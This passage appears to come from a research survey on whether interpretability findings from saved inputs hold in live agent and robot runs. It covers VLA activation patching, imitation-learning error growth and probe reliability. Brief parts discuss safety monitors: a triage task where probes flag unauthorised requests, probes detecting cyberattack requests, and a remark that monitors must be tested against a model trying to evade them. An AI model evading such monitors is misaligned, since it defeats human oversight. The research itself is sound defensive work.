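Even in software, an agent's environment can be hard to restore exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They restored each state and had a fixed script, rather than a language model, continue from it. Although the snapshots were identical and the restored process used the same random seed as the original, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the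 time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The snapshots had not recorded how far the run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 states matched. Only a comparison with the original run exposed the fault. The five restored copies of each state had always agreed with one another and the final grade never changed, so comparing copies or checking outcomes would have missed it.

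Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the control that is missing from the web study. They work in a simulated back office for an online shop, and replay every recorded action to confirm that the environment responds exactly as before. To test whether a different action would have rescued a failed run, they restore the state before the chosen step, insert the new action and let the same agent continue five times. They also do this with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The effect of the change is

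(success rate after the new action) − (success rate after the original action)

The subtraction removes successes that the agent would have had anyway on a second attempt. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that this is necessary because, when an agent's choices are partly random, repeating one step also redraws every random choice after it.

The same point applies to *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which uses an intervention much like the web study's. It deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run from that step with all earlier steps unchanged, and attributes every later difference to the missing document. That attribution is justified only if replaying the run with the document in place would have reproduced the original exactly.

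Researchers have much less control over live websites. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as obstacles that a text record cannot overcome. For example, a researcher cannot restore someone else's online shop to an earlier state. With a saved prompt, the researcher can still patch a single decision made on such a site, but cannot follow what would have happened next.

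Even perfect restoration would not make later steps comparable as patching requires. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file at step three. A researcher can remove the error from the agent's history, but the file will still be missing, so the corrected history won't match the agent's environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that editing the history alone measures the direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure the total effect, the researcher has to restart from before the error and let the agent run both with and without it. The prompts in the two runs will soon differ in length and content, so a given position in one will have no obvious match in the other. The researcher can still compare how often each version succeeds, as Canale and Soulis do. Robot models whose inputs keep the same layout at every step are easier to compare, as in the whole-episode patching by Grant and colleagues.

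## The view that every finding must be tested again in live runs

On a middle view, static tests can suggest hypotheses but not prove them. A researcher may use saved inputs to find a feature, a probe direction or a set of important layers, but should not call it part of how the model produces its behaviour until an intervention in live runs has the predicted effect. Grant and colleagues follow this rule for the SAEs and probes they train on recorded activations.

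One reason to retest every finding in live runs is that static tests often measure a proxy for behaviour, such as reconstruction error or probe accuracy, which may leave out something the behaviour depends on. Another is that a fixed dataset can't measure the part of an intervention's effect that arises when the model's changed actions alter its later inputs. A live run tests for both problems at once, so when a finding fails, the run alone doesn't show which problem was responsible.

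Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument of this kind in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They propose judging interpretability research by the decisions and interventions it makes possible, including how precisely the work specifies an action and how well it has been tested. One reason they give is that an insight is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis if it leads to an intervention that works. They also defend exploratory work without a tested application, because other researchers can build on it. They ask for realistic settings, but not for live runs in particular.

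The largest body of evidence comes from Grant and colleagues, who ran more than 420,000 episodes on six robot policies. Five are VLAs: π0.5, X-VLA, SmolVLA, GR00T N1.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements instead of tokens. The sixth, ACT, takes no instructions and serves as a control. Nearly all the episodes took place in four simulated benchmarks, but some trials used π0.5 on a physical arm.

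### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

Grant and colleagues' averaged SAE reconstructed π0.5's activations closely but left the robot almost unable to finish a task. They also trained SAEs that reconstruct each position separately, and compared the two kinds on all five VLAs. In each test they replaced the activations at one layer with the reconstruction, then averaged the results over layers.

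| Model | Success without SAE | Separate positions | Averaged positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging ruined performance in two models, made little difference in two others and worked better than separate reconstruction for X-VLA. Reconstruction scores would not have predicted these results. When positions were reconstructed separately, X-VLA's error was less than half of π0.5's (0.008 against 0.018), but the SAE lowered X-VLA's success rate by 45 percentage points and π0.5's by only 9.

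The result also depends on how a researcher puts the reconstruction back into the model. When the team added the SAE's change to the original activations instead of replacing them, the success rate with averaged SAEs rose from 0% to 73.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 2% to 82% for GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% for X-VLA. Each figure comes from a single test condition, and the team has no such result for π0.5. So a failure in live runs may come from how the researcher intervened, even if the features are sound.

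A live test can also fail to detect a feature that matters. When Grant and colleagues removed single features associated with a concept, success didn't change in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. They think the models spread each concept over several features, so the rest make up for the one removed.

### Prompts that probes can read

Grant and colleagues gave the models correct instructions, empty ones, negated ones and ones that named the wrong object. A linear probe on the late layers identified the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy in every VLA, but the models' behaviour often didn't match the prompt. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 runs. Naming the wrong object had no statistically significant effect on where its hand ended up.

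π0.5 does seem to use its prompt. An empty prompt cut its success rate from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object, where the robot picks up different objects, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal, where one scene allows several tasks. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models rely on language mainly when the scene leaves the goal unclear. Some of the drop may come from a context shift, since an empty prompt looks unlike the instructions used in training.

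Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran a cleaner test in which they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object that the robot could see and reach. Across four models in simulation, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs and for the requested one in at most 13%. On a physical robot, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of runs. Yet probes on π0.5 and a later GR00T model identified the requested object almost perfectly.

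The accuracy of these probes is less surprising than it sounds, because Jiang and colleagues trained them on activations at the positions of the instruction's own words. The probes only had to detect that the network had not erased those words. A static test might also have revealed the failure if it had checked the direction of the predicted movements. The team compared the movements that the models predicted for the same image under different instructions, and found that changing the target changed the movement. They measured the size of the change but not whether it pointed towards the new object.

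Live runs were more informative than classification accuracy about where the instruction has its effect. In the vision-language part of π0.5, Grant and colleagues could classify the goal with 56.4% accuracy at the first layer, rising to 76.4% at layer 13. They then replaced the instruction with filler words and tried to restore the goal by editing activations at the instruction's positions. Early trials failed at layer 9 and at layer 13, which a researcher going by classification accuracy would have chosen. Adding a single direction at layer 2 led the robot to complete the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction and 139 of 150 for the real instruction.

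### One task's activations in another task

Grant and colleagues got their best-known result from whole-episode patching, which copies activations recorded during a "source" task into a run on a "target" task. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two layers of the action expert at all 50 positions where the model computes its movements.

To decide which task the robot's movements resembled, they computed at each step

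Δ_t = cos(a_t, source movement) − cos(a_t, target movement)

where a_t is the movement under injection, and the other two are the movements at the same step in ordinary runs of the two tasks. The cosine is 1 when two movements point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If Δ_t lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the step counts as a tie. The main figures leave out ties and give the share of the remaining cases that favour the source.

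| Model | Target task completed | Favours source, ties excluded | Favours source, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Ties barely matter for π0.5, where they make up 0.3% of steps, but they matter a great deal for X-VLA. X-VLA's last figure uses the velocity of the robot's hand. When the team compared the model's output movements instead, 60% of its steps were ties and only 39.5% of all steps favoured the source. Ties don't explain GR00T's fall to 6.7%, since they made up only 5.6% of its steps. The first figure compares output movements and the second compares hand velocities.

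The two figures near one half combine results that differ widely. SmolVLA's 52.1% covers injections into the action expert, which favoured the source in 78.6% of cases, and injections into the vision-language part, which did so in 25.6%. GR00T ranged from 85.6% on one group of tasks to 33.3% on another. A rate of one half is also not evidence of partial copying, because when the team injected random vectors of matching length into π0.5, 45.5% of 200 episodes favoured the source.

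Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after fine-tuning π0.5 on 335 human-controlled episodes. One task was to put a soft toy in a bowl, and the other was to stack blocks. When they injected activations from the block task, the arm stacked blocks in all 26 runs, although the prompt asked for the toy. When they injected activations from the toy task and the prompt asked for blocks, the arm moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs and reached for it but failed to grasp it in the other eight. Without injection, the arm never did the task that the prompt hadn't asked for, and with random vectors it did so once in 48 runs.

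The team then moved the source object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs with injection, the arm went to the old position, where it closed its gripper on air or, if another block was there, picked that up.

### Are the movements bound to coordinates?

Grant and colleagues conclude that the injected activations carry a "coordinate-bound" motor program, which sends the arm to fixed places in the workspace rather than to objects. They argue that this is why VLAs often fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

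Their method of injection makes this hard to test. The action expert has 18 layers, and once a researcher has overwritten the last two at every position, nothing in the current image can affect the movement. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random noise ε and adding a series of corrections with sum S. In the recorded run, the source movement was therefore a_source = ε_source + S. The injected activations fix the corrections, so the new movement is

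a = ε_new + S = a_source + (ε_new − ε_source)

Reusing the same noise reproduces the recorded movement exactly, as the team confirmed in simulation. They did reuse the noise on the physical arm, so the arm received the recorded commands. It would have gone to the old position whether the network represents coordinates, objects or anything else. In these live runs, the arm's movements still changed the camera image, but the image could no longer affect how the arm moved.

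The simulated runs used fresh noise, which makes the copy much less exact. In two trial draws, the difference in noise shifted the movement by 2.18 and 3.73, while the movement was only 1.03 long. So the 99.6% figure describes which task the movements resembled more, not how closely the robot reproduced them.

The team's controls rule out some other explanations. The random vectors were at least as far from the model's normal activations as the recorded ones, so a large or unfamiliar disturbance isn't enough to produce the source movement. The effect was also just as strong in models fine-tuned on a tenth of the data. But playing back recorded commands would give the same results. A more informative test mixed recorded and live activations, which leaves the current image some influence. With equal parts of each, 34 of 35 episodes favoured the source, but only 4 did when one quarter of the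 mix was recorded.

In another control, the team shuffled the order of the recorded steps, and the share of episodes favouring the source fell only from 100% to 87%. Since a shuffled sequence can also score highly, a high score doesn't establish that the robot followed the original trajectory. Comparing whole paths gives better evidence. On LIBERO-Goal, the path of the robot's hand was closer to the source path than to the target path in 90.7% of 270 episodes. The team acknowledges that it did not shift the entire simulated world, a test that would distinguish fixed coordinates from positions relative to the scene.

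The most direct evidence comes from running the policy without injection, and it counts against the strong version of the claim. On the physical arm, unmodified π0.5 reached for the displaced object. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates therefore belong to the injected program. But if the unmodified policy can follow a moved object, the replay experiment cannot explain why it sometimes fails to do so.

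Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, studied those failures without replay. They moved objects in LIBERO-Goal and recorded where π0.5 first closed its gripper. It reached the object in all 40 runs when the shift was under 20 cm, in 55% of 40 runs between 20 and 30 cm, and in 24% of 100 runs beyond 30 cm. The shifts on the UR10e fall in the range where π0.5 still reached the object.

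They then swapped the target with another object and blocked one of two routes by which the instruction can affect movement. Under a strict count, the unmodified model reached the target in 29 of 200 runs. It never reached the target when they stopped the image positions from reading the instruction, but it reached it in 64 runs when they instead stopped the action positions from reading the instruction directly. This suggests that π0.5 uses the image to find the named object, while the direct route pulls the arm towards where that object stood during training. The coordinate-bound account describes this pull fairly well but does not describe the whole policy.

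Zhang and colleagues also found that when they asked for a different object in an unchanged scene, π0.5 usually went to where that object had been in training. Jiang and colleagues found that it usually stayed with the original object. The teams used different sets of requests, and it is unclear why their results differ.

### When accurate estimates lead to poor decisions

Erramilli (2026) approaches the problem from control theory in *ObserverBench*. An "observer" estimates something from a model's internals, a "controller" uses the estimate to choose an action, and a loss scores the result. For example, a probe that flags risky requests is an observer, and a rule that blocks the riskiest tenth is a controller. Each task fixes everything except the observer, then reports the accuracy of the observer's estimates separately from the resulting loss.

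The benchmark has three modes. For closed-loop control, the controller repeatedly edits a model's activations to bring some quantity to a desired value. For effect prediction, it chooses one intervention from a list. For safety triage, it decides which cases to check when the number of checks is limited.

For the first mode, Erramilli derives how far the true quantity will be from its desired value after T edits, assuming that the system is linear and every edit uses the same direction:

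true error = pᵀê − m − ρ(1 − pᵀ)ê

Here ê is the error the observer reports at the start, and each edit multiplies that error by p. The gap between the true and estimated values at the start is m, and ρ is how much more the true quantity responds to an edit than the observer predicts, as a fraction of the predicted response. Suppose that the estimate is correct at the start (m = 0) and the reported error is 1, but the true quantity moves only 80% as far as predicted, so that ρ = −0.2. After enough edits, pᵀ is close to zero, so the estimate has almost reached the target, but the true quantity is still about 0.2 short of it.

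In small transformers trained for the purpose, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.952 with the actual errors, even though these models are not linear. However, "closed loop" has a narrower meaning here than in robotics. The controller reads and edits a network's activations for 15 steps, and no outside environment responds.

The effect-prediction tasks show that a better estimate may not improve a decision. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the controller had to choose which attention heads to switch off so that the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence fell by a set amount. An observer that allowed for interactions between groups of heads predicted average effects with 18.8% less error than one that added up the heads' separate effects, but its choices were not reliably better. An average doesn't show how much the effect varies between prompts. If the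 aim is a reduction of 1, an intervention that alternates between 0 and 2 has the right average but misses the target every time. When Erramilli trained observers to predict the loss itself, their choices had 18.5% less loss in GPT-2 and 8.9% less in Qwen2.5-7B than the choices of observers trained on averages.

For the smallest target reduction in GPT-2, even the interventions those observers selected gave a higher loss than leaving the model alone.

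In a safety task, Qwen2.5-7B received requests, some of which exceeded the user's permissions. The controller could block 10% of requests and send another 10% for review. A probe separated the two kinds of request perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but its average loss was 3.334. Multiplying its score by the seriousness of the request lowered the AUROC to 0.954, but also reduced the loss to 2.155 because unauthorised deletions now ranked above unauthorised reads. The model's own output scores, weighted in the same way, gave the lowest loss of the three, at 1.744.

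These results support testing a finding on the decision it is meant to guide. They don't show that the test has to be a live run, since the effect-prediction and safety tasks use fixed inputs and the control task has no environment. The problems showed up in static tests scored on the right outcome. Erramilli treats the benchmark as one stage of testing and notes that a monitor that does well on it must still be tested against a model that tries to evade the monitor.

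### The cost of live tests

Testing every finding in live runs takes a lot of time and computing. The study by Grant and colleagues took about 10,000 hours on A100 processors, more than a year on a single one. Physical trials are slower and usually much smaller. The 18 successes in 26 runs on the UR10e, for instance, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 50% to 84%.

More runs do not always mean more independent evidence. On one long task, π0.5 failed in all 25 runs from one block of random seeds, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of 25 runs from neighbouring blocks. Anyone who tested only the first block would have concluded that the policy could not do the task. The tests of empty prompts on π0.5 used 500 runs per group of tasks, but all 50 runs of a task began from the same arrangement of objects, so the 500 runs covered only ten starting arrangements.

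A result from one environment may also not hold in another. X-VLA's movements favoured the source task in 99.8% of cases in LIBERO, but in 54.2% on a different simulated arm, the WidowX. An SAE trained on X-VLA's first layer in LIBERO explained 99% of the variance there and 34% on the WidowX. With an empty prompt, one version of SmolVLA failed in all 500 LIBERO-Object runs, while another completed 82% of the MetaWorld benchmark's easy tasks.

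Live tests in familiar scenes can support the wrong conclusion about a mechanism. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the direct route from instruction to movement in the original LIBERO scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs. A researcher who saw only these live runs would have concluded that the route hardly matters, because its effect appeared only after the objects had moved.

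Success in LIBERO is also a weak test because a controller with no trained policy can usually achieve it. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) built one that looks up similar moments in the human demonstrations and blends the movements that followed them. It completed 91.7% of LIBERO runs, more than some of the VLAs they tested. An intervention that leaves LIBERO success unchanged may therefore have preserved only the model's ability to repeat familiar movements.

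Grachev and colleagues also tested a static score as a less demanding substitute for live runs. For each held-out frame, the score measures whether similar movements followed the frames that a network represents most similarly. Across networks, it correlated at 0.78 with the look-up controller's success in live runs. It clearly identified one badly damaged network but did not reliably rank networks of similar quality. Researchers could use a score like this to rule out poor candidates before running a robot, then use live runs to choose between the close ones.

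## Does feedback magnify small errors or correct them?

All three views depend on what happens to a small error once a model has acted on it. If the model's later actions correct the error, tests on saved inputs describe a live run fairly well. If they enlarge it, a finding that was almost right on saved inputs may be useless a hundred steps later. The theory of how these errors grow or shrink comes from control engineering and from imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings.

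### The compounding-error bound

A copied policy influences its own later inputs, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that its errors can therefore compound. Suppose that the copy chooses a wrong action with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + εT²

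If the copy kept visiting the expert's states whatever it did, it would make only εT mistakes on average.

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can lead to errors on up to T steps. If ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a copy that never recovers from a mistake is in error for an average of about 4.9 steps, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later inputs.

Recovery may also be possible but rare. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction whose formula fits a two-valued sequence in which a mistake reverses every later output until a second mistake reverses them back. With the same numbers, the predictor makes about 4.7 mistakes, so this kind of recovery barely helps.

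Ross and colleagues also prove a milder bound, uεT, where ε is the error rate on the states that the copy itself visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. When even the expert could not recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound can again grow with T².

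*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) connects the two bounds. The worst case arises when the copy cannot match the expert exactly, however much data it has, and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visits, so the recordings don't show how to recover. If the copy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own states is at most Cε, and the extra cost is at most the smaller of CuεT and εT². With C = 5 and u = 2, the limit in the example above falls from 10 to 1.

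One example of harmful feedback is a driving model that receives its previous action as an input. Human drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so repeating the last action matches the recordings almost all the time. In a live run, if the model brakes once by mistake, that action becomes its next input and it keeps braking. The model could score very well on recordings and still fail this way.

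*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner that cannot copy the expert everywhere has to make some mistakes, and must interact with the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance. This supports the case for live tests.

The same reasoning applies to steering, with the unsteered model in place of the expert. Suppose steering changes the chosen action on one in a thousand of the inputs that arise in unsteered runs. If the steered and unsteered runs share the same random draws, at least 90% of 100-step runs will contain no change, so steering can change the success rate by at most ten percentage points. A researcher could establish this limit with a static test, which supports the view that static findings carry over. However, the limit is useful only for interventions that rarely change an action.

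### One bias, three outcomes

Robot movements are continuous, and steering usually changes nearly all of them by a small amount. Counting changed actions therefore gives an ε close to 1, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The outcome depends instead on how the policy responds once it is off course.

The earlier example of a steered arm illustrates this if the policy can move the arm away from its target as well as towards it. Let x be the arm's distance from the target in metres, u = −kx + b its movement, and x + u its next position. Steering adds the bias b, again 0.01 m, at every step. From x = 0, the offset grows as follows:

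| Response to an offset | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0.2: moves back by a fifth of it | 0.04 m | 0.05 m |
| k = 0: ignores it | 0.10 m | 1.00 m |
| k = −0.05: moves further away | 0.13 m | 26.1 m |

The static error is 1 cm in all three cases, which differ only in k, the fraction of the existing offset that the model corrects at each step. With k = 0.2, the offset settles at 5 cm. With k = 0, it grows by 1 cm per step. With k = −0.05, each step enlarges the existing offset by 5% and then adds another centimetre. After ten steps, the last two cases differ by less than 3 cm, so a short live trial might not distinguish them.

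Small static errors can also do damage without feedback, as may have happened with the accurate SAE reconstruction that ruined π0.5's success.

Suppose instead that the movement bias b is zero but the position reading is wrong by a constant d, so that u = −k(x + d). For any k between 0 and 1, the robot settles at x = −d, where the reading is zero. Increasing k within this range would reduce the effect of a movement bias, but here it only brings the robot to the wrong place sooner. An intervention on activations that represent an object's position may act like a false reading, while one close to the model's output may act more like a movement bias.

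A policy trained on good demonstrations can still have a negative k. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this kind of failure can occur even in an environment where disturbances die away both without control and under the expert's control. They construct pairs of environments, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert's way of acting stabilises its own environment but not the other. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the demonstrations well will destabilise one of the two, and its error there grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

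Simchowitz and colleagues constructed this worst case for their proof. In a simulation of it, a controller that did nothing eventually outperformed every learned policy. The researchers also identify ways to avoid the failure. The demonstrations can cover a wider range of states, or the policy can be more complex. For example, it can execute a "chunk" of several actions before taking a new observation, or it can be a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing random noise. π0.5 generates chunks in a similar way, so the theorem does not imply that its errors must grow exponentially.

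### Logs from a loop can give the wrong sign

Feedback can make estimates of a policy's corrections, or of the effect of one of its features, badly wrong when they are drawn from logs of live runs. Suppose a system's output is y = 2u + v, where u is its input and v is an outside disturbance, and a controller tries to hold y near zero by setting u = −0.5y. Every logged pair then satisfies y = −2u, so a regression of y on u gives a slope of −2, although raising u by 1 would raise y by 2 if v stayed the same. The slope reflects the controller's rule rather than the system's response, and more data of the same kind would not change it.

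In control theory, recovering a system's true response from data collected under feedback is called closed-loop identification, and *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) is a standard reference. As Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) explain in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*, feedback makes the input depend on the noise, so methods that assume the two are unrelated give biased answers. Enqvist demonstrates this in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10* with 10,000 samples from a simple loop. A standard model of the right size gets the response wrong, while one that also describes the noise correctly estimates it accurately.

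Another remedy is to add a known random signal r, so that u = r − 0.5y. Solving the two equations gives

y = r + v/2

u = r/2 − v/4

If r and v are independent and vary by the same amount, regressing y on u now gives 1.2, which has the right sign but is still too low. Dividing the response of y to r by the response of u to r gives 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, the correct answer.

Good control makes accurate estimation harder. Abdalmoaty and Smith show that, when noise is small, the variance of the usual estimates is proportional to 1/|S|², where S is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after the controller responds. With the same test signal, a controller that removes nine tenths of each disturbance makes the variance a hundred times as large as it would be without feedback.

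Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake. Suppose a feature becomes active when a robot's arm drifts off course and then helps correct the drift. In the logs, high activity would accompany large drift, and a researcher might conclude that the feature causes the drift. Small random changes to the feature during live runs would serve the same purpose as r. Changing the feature on saved inputs would also avoid the mistake, because the researcher sets its value, but would measure only the direct effect.

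### Protection against sensor errors

Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found a property of robot policies that looks protective in a static test but largely disappears in live runs. Malili trained diffusion policies and plain feed-forward networks in simulation to pick up a can or fit a nut onto a peg. Their inputs were numbers such as the object's position, not images, and Malili added random noise to that position during training.

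The trained policies responded less to the noisy reading than policies trained without noise. They could do so because the people giving the demonstrations steered towards the object, so the arm's own position also indicated where the object was. If V is the variance of the error in that indirect estimate and s² is the variance of the noise, the policy keeps a fraction

α = V/(V + s²)

of its normal response to the reading. For diffusion policies trained on the can task with 12 mm of noise, α was about 0.25. On recorded states, a reading that was wrong by 10 mm changed the movement only as much as a 2.5 mm error normally would.

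In a live run, the policy moves the arm, so a false reading also affects the arm's position. Suppose the arm goes wherever the policy estimates the object to be, and the policy treats that position as independent evidence in its next estimate. With α = 0.25 and a constant error of 10 mm, successive estimates are wrong by 2.5, 4.4 and 5.8 mm, approaching the full 10 mm.

Malili also argues more generally that a policy that follows real objects must follow a constant false reading too. Until the gripper touches the object, the false reading produces exactly the same inputs as an object that really is in the reported position.

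The experiments mostly agree. Malili added a constant error of 10 mm to the readings and recorded where each policy closed its gripper. Fifteen noise-trained policies were competent enough, and had a low enough α, for a clear test. In all 15, the live response was larger than α, although for one the 95% interval reached down to α. Eight followed the false reading fully, by a criterion that required at least 80% of the response of a policy trained without noise. The other seven followed it partly. Three of these were feed-forward networks that also followed real movements of the object only 60% to 81% of the way, so they were sluggish rather than protected from the error. The other four were diffusion policies, which may have kept some protection, but Malili did not check how closely they followed real movements.

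This is a feedback effect, not just a context shift. Even when the formula for α remains correct at every step, the reading affects the arm's position, which adds an error that the static test leaves out.

Even so, α predicted success. With perfect readings, diffusion policies trained on the can task with 0, 6, 12 and 24 mm of noise succeeded in 100%, 88%, 65% and 22% of runs. Malili fitted a curve relating α to these success rates. Before running policies trained at two new noise levels, Malili used the curve to predict that they would succeed in 76.0% and 40.2% of runs. They succeeded in 75.8% and 37.5%. However, a curve based only on the amount of training noise was about as accurate, predicting 74.7% and 39.7%, so the experiment does not show that a low α causes failure.

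A researcher with only the static test would probably have preferred policies with a low α because they seemed better protected, even though live runs of similar policies showed that a low α was a warning sign.

### What happens to one wrong movement

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured how the effects of a single wrong movement spread in twelve simulated manipulation tasks, using diffusion policies on some and the VLA GR00T N1.5 on others. At each chosen state, Goyal made several copies of the simulation, changed one movement by about the policy's typical prediction error, and tracked the distance between the altered run and a matching unaltered one.

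In what Goyal calls the open-loop condition, the robot replayed the remaining recorded actions regardless of the result. In the closed-loop condition, the policy chose a new action at every step. "Open loop" here means that the policy cannot respond to the error. It is not a static test, because the simulated robot moves in both conditions.

For each state, Goyal fitted a rate λ to

log(distance after j steps) ≈ constant + λj

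A state counts as expanding if, at the fitted rate, the distance would at least double over the period measured, and as contracting if it would shrink by at least half. The direction must also be statistically clear. All other states go into a middle group.

Over 24 steps without replanning, at most 5.5% of states were contracting in any combination of task and data source. Between 3% and 31% were expanding, and most fell in the middle group. When Goyal fitted only the first eight steps of the same runs, 40% to 85% of states were expanding and contracting states were still rare. The distance typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Some of the early growth may reflect the time the arm takes to carry out the altered command.

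Replanning at every step did not reliably correct the error. Only 3 to 88 states per task were contracting, and almost none of the states that were expanding without replanning became contracting with it. More often they moved to the middle group, where the error neither clearly grows nor shrinks. For the diffusion policies, part of this change may come from measuring the open-loop rates over eight steps of planned actions and the closed-loop rates over 24 steps.

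Errors in the middle group can still add up when steering is applied repeatedly. In the position example with k = 0, a single push of 0.01 m leaves a constant offset of 0.01 m, so λ is zero, but the same push at every step produces an offset of 1 m after 100 steps. Goyal injected only one error at a time and did not measure how repeated errors combine. A persistent offset does not always cause failure, since a robot can reach for a cup along a slightly different path and still pick it up.

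Some of this behaviour may be predictable without live runs. Goyal trained a separate network to tell expanding from contracting states using camera images and the robot's own position readings. For errors without replanning, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 on the tasks and data sources with enough examples. Its predictions were less consistent for errors with replanning, which makes sense because those errors also depend on how the policy responds.

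### Replay against unaided forecasts

Letting errors build up over many steps can make an offline test worse, even in a system with feedback. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, found this in a simulation of a wheeled robot following a curved path. The robot estimated its position from the turning of its wheels and from occasional measurements of landmarks, and a controller steered it using the estimate. Errors in the estimate therefore changed where the robot went and what it measured next.

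The paper compares six estimators under 24 sets of sensing conditions. In a replay test, each estimator processed the same recorded journey, including its landmark measurements. In a forecast test, each continued estimating for 20 steps with wheel data but no landmark measurements. The paper calls this a "rollout", but it is a static test, because the estimates did not affect the recorded journey. In live runs, the controller used the estimates to steer.

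| Offline test | Rank correlation with live tracking error | Conditions where it chose the wrong estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, position error | 0.923 | 5 of 24 |
| Replay, heading error | 0.881 | 19 of 24 |
| 20-step forecast, position error | 0.774 | 18 of 24 |

When replay of position chose the wrong estimator, the live tracking error was usually only slightly higher than with the best one available. Across all 24 conditions, the error averaged 0.5 cm above the best available estimator's when replay of position made the choice, and 2.7 cm above it when the forecast test did.

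The forecasts were less useful because they left out corrections that the robot would normally receive. Raghavan and Singh confirmed this by separately varying forecast length and the frequency of landmark updates. With updates at every step, the correlation was 0.92 for 20-step forecasts and 0.90 for 80-step forecasts. With no updates, it fell to 0.77 and 0.32, respectively. Choosing an estimator by the 80-step forecast without updates gave the wrong one in all 24 conditions.

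This result suggests that a static test of an interpretability finding should give the model new information as often as a live run would. For example, a probe on an agent that reads a web page after every action might do better on replayed transcripts that include those pages than on long continuations without them. The result comes from one simulated robot with a three-number state. Driving researchers face a harder version of the problem when they compare scores on logs with scores in simulation.

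The correlations also overstate how useful the offline tests are for choosing an estimator. Each is calculated across 144 estimator-condition pairs, and poor sensing tends to raise both offline and live errors. A test can therefore achieve a high correlation by separating easy conditions from hard ones. Heading error reached a correlation of 0.881 this way but identified the best estimator in only 5 of the 24 conditions.

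## Do probes still read correctly on inputs the agent produced?

A probe that only reads activations doesn't affect the run, so it should score about as well on an agent's live runs as on recordings of the same agent doing the same tasks. When a probe fails on agent transcripts, the likely causes are that the transcripts differ from its training data or that the model itself has changed.

An agent's transcript may be hundreds of times longer than the probe's training prompts. It may also use a different format, which weakened the web-agent probe described above. The agent may reach situations that the training data lack, such as the tenth turn of a conversation in which it has been defending a strange claim. Developers may also keep training the model after fitting the probe, sometimes with a probe's score as the reward. This changes the weights, so the argument that a network is a fixed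 function no longer applies.

### Long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to flag prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They used fixed prompts and no agent. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the attack request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

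The simplest probe averages a linear score over all n tokens:

score = (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n

A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 makes up only 1/9,000 of the tokens in this average. Taking the highest token score instead avoids the dilution but gives harmless text more chances to set off the probe. Suppose one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens then causes a false alarm about 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

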